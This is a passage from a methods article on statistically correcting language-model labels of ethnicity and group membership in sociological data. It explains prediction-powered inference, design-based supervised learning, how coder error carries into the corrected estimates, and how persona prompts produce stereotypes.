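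Zhang and colleagues then had the model decide whether group membership mattered before it answered the question. This raised Luna's accuracy to 89.7% on the questions where group membership did matter, but Luna decided that it mattered in 96.7% of all the recruitment questions, when the correct share was half. Its accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment fell from about 44% to 14%, and its overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. When the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first step, overall accuracy rose to 85.9%. Luna answered much better when it didn't have to judge whether group membership mattered, which is a good reason for a person to make that decision and write it into the codebook.

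### Correcting the total afterwards

A sociologist who needs only a total can leave the model's labels uncorrected and estimate their average error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for this that makes no assumptions about the model.

Suppose a model marks 8% of 10,000 people as members of a minority. Coders then label a random sample of 500 of them and find that 13% are members, while the model marked 9% of the same 500. The model is 4 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is

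$$8 + (13 - 9) = 12\%.$$

In general, if $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's label for person $i$ (1 for a member, 0 otherwise) and $Y_i$ is the coders' label, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{everyone}} \hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (Y_i - \hat{Y}_i),$$

where $N$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 500. The result is 12% rather than the coders' 13% because the model marked slightly more people in the sample than in the full dataset. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too many minority members.

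The benefit depends on how often the model and the coders disagree about individuals. If $p$ is the share of people whom the model marks, $d$ the share of the sample on which it disagrees with the coders, and $\delta$ the gap between their totals, a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance of about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - \delta^2}{n}.$$

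The coders found 65 members in the sample and the model marked 45 people. If 40 people are on both lists, the lists differ on 30 people, so $d = 0.06$. The 95% margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the coders' labels alone. The coders would have to label about 900 people to get the same margin without the model. But if only 20 people are on both lists, the margin is 3.3 points, and the sociologist would do better to use the coders' labels alone.

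Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for social science called design-based supervised learning. It first trains a small statistical model to predict the coders' labels from the language model's labels and other information. It then gives every person a corrected value:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat{g}_i).$$

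Here $\hat{g}_i$ is the prediction, $R_i$ is 1 if the coders labelled the person and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that they would. With 500 of 10,000 people sampled, that chance is 0.05. If the prediction is 0 but the coders find that the person is a member, the corrected value is $1/0.05 = 20$, because each sampled person represents 20 people.

People can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the researcher knows each person's chance and none is zero. This is useful for small groups. If 6% of owners are Black, a simple random sample of 500 would contain only about 30 Black owners, so the sociologist could sample more heavily among owners whom the model labels Black or leaves unlabelled.

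Comparing groups takes an extra step, because Egami and colleagues designed their method for labels that are the outcome of an analysis. In a study of bank loans, the outcome is rejection, and the label, ethnicity, is the explanation. For a simple comparison, the sociologist can correct the share of owners who are Black and the share who are both Black and rejected, then divide the second by the first to get the rejection rate among Black owners.

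Egami and colleagues show that accurate labels can still give misleading results. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested their correction method on 18 real datasets. In one, a model's labels gave an estimate of the share of misinformation that was 9 percentage points off. Correcting the estimate with 100 hand-coded texts removed nearly all of this bias. The corrected estimate had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand-coded texts alone.

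Correcting a model's labels does not always make the model worth using. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that analyses with uncorrected labels reported nonexistent effects 30% to 38% of the time, compared with an accepted rate of 5%. Correction largely fixed this, but when researchers had 1,000 hand-coded texts, those texts alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones. In Wang and Li's experiments with comments and protest reports, the simple correction applied to hard labels was less accurate than the hand-coded texts alone for all three models, but Egami and colleagues' method, applied to probabilities, was more accurate in every case. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many hand-coded cases a study needs.

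### What the coders have to get right

BIRDiE recovers group differences by making an assumption about surnames, whereas these corrections rely on the coders. If the true share in the sample were 15% and the coders found only 13%, the corrected estimate would also be two points too low, at 12% instead of 14%. Coders who label Karen Miller as White because they picture her that way would therefore replace the model's default with their own.

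Having an expert settle doubtful cases helps only if the expert also sees some cases on which the coders agree. Two coders with the same default will agree about Miller, so an expert who reviews only disagreements would miss the error. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes sending an expert a random sample of all cases, with a higher sampling rate where the coders disagree. In the paper's experiments, combining the expert's labels with the coders' reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The method assumes that the expert applies the study's definition correctly.

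Coders should also label each case before they see the model's answer, because the answer could influence them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and models can share annotation work, followed this order for that reason.

The sample must also represent the full dataset. The model's blanks need not be a problem, because the sociologist can count them as "not marked" and let the correction account for them. Missing answers from the coders, or from owners who don't reply to a survey, are more serious. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that if the chance of an answer being missing depends on the answer itself, every method they tested is biased, including an analysis of the hand-coded cases alone. They also warn against using the same cases to train a model and to correct it, because this makes the model look more accurate than it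 is. For the same reason, the sociologist should not refine the prompt on the 500 cases that will later correct the total.

Some studies have no trustworthy labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers a method that combines several imperfect labels for each text. The basic version of the method assumes that the errors in those labels are independent among texts with the same true label. Labels from several language models would probably violate this assumption, because the models learn from overlapping text.

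Correcting the total leaves each person's label unchanged. The sociologist could publish an accurate share of Black owners from a file that still lists many of them as White, and a later researcher who used the file without the correction would repeat the error.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Questions such as whether an article is offensive have no single set of correct labels, so researchers often tell a model to answer as a member of a particular group to get other viewpoints. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared nine ways of doing this in five open-weight models. Each prompt assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), asked the model to think of such a person, or continued an interview in which the person had already stated her race and gender. Each prompt also signalled the group with a label, a label and its category ("a person of gender 'female'"),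 or a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

Names and the interview format reduced stereotyped words and also prevented responses in the wrong language. When an English prompt told OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, about 99% of its self-descriptions were not in English. In the interview format, all were in English.

The study also compared the models' survey answers with those of real Americans, and found that fewer stereotypes did not necessarily mean more accurate opinions. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the interview format with explicit labels reduced the average distance from the real answers from 0.14 to 0.12, where random answers would score 0.25. Replacing the label with a name made almost no difference. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers. A name may reduce stereotypes because the model doesn't recognise the group. Some models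 took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and in one case described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

Mehrotra and colleagues instead ask people from each group. Their method starts with a model's ratings of all the texts and corrects them separately for each group, using a small number of ratings from that group's members. After a first random batch of human ratings, it predicts where the model's errors are largest and collects more ratings there. In the test on offensive comments, with 200 human ratings, the confidence intervals for the age groups contained the true average in 95% of trials, compared with 13% when GPT-5.2 answered in the role of each group without correction. For people aged 50 and over, the average error fell from 28 percentage points to 5.

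Concentrating on difficult groups raised the average error across the age groups to 6.0 points, from 3.9 when the researchers chose the ratings at random and applied the same kind of correction. The test is also of little use for racial defaults, because on average only about 7 of the 200 ratings came from Black people, fewer than the 9 that random selection produced. Seven ratings are far too few to establish how Black readers judge these comments.
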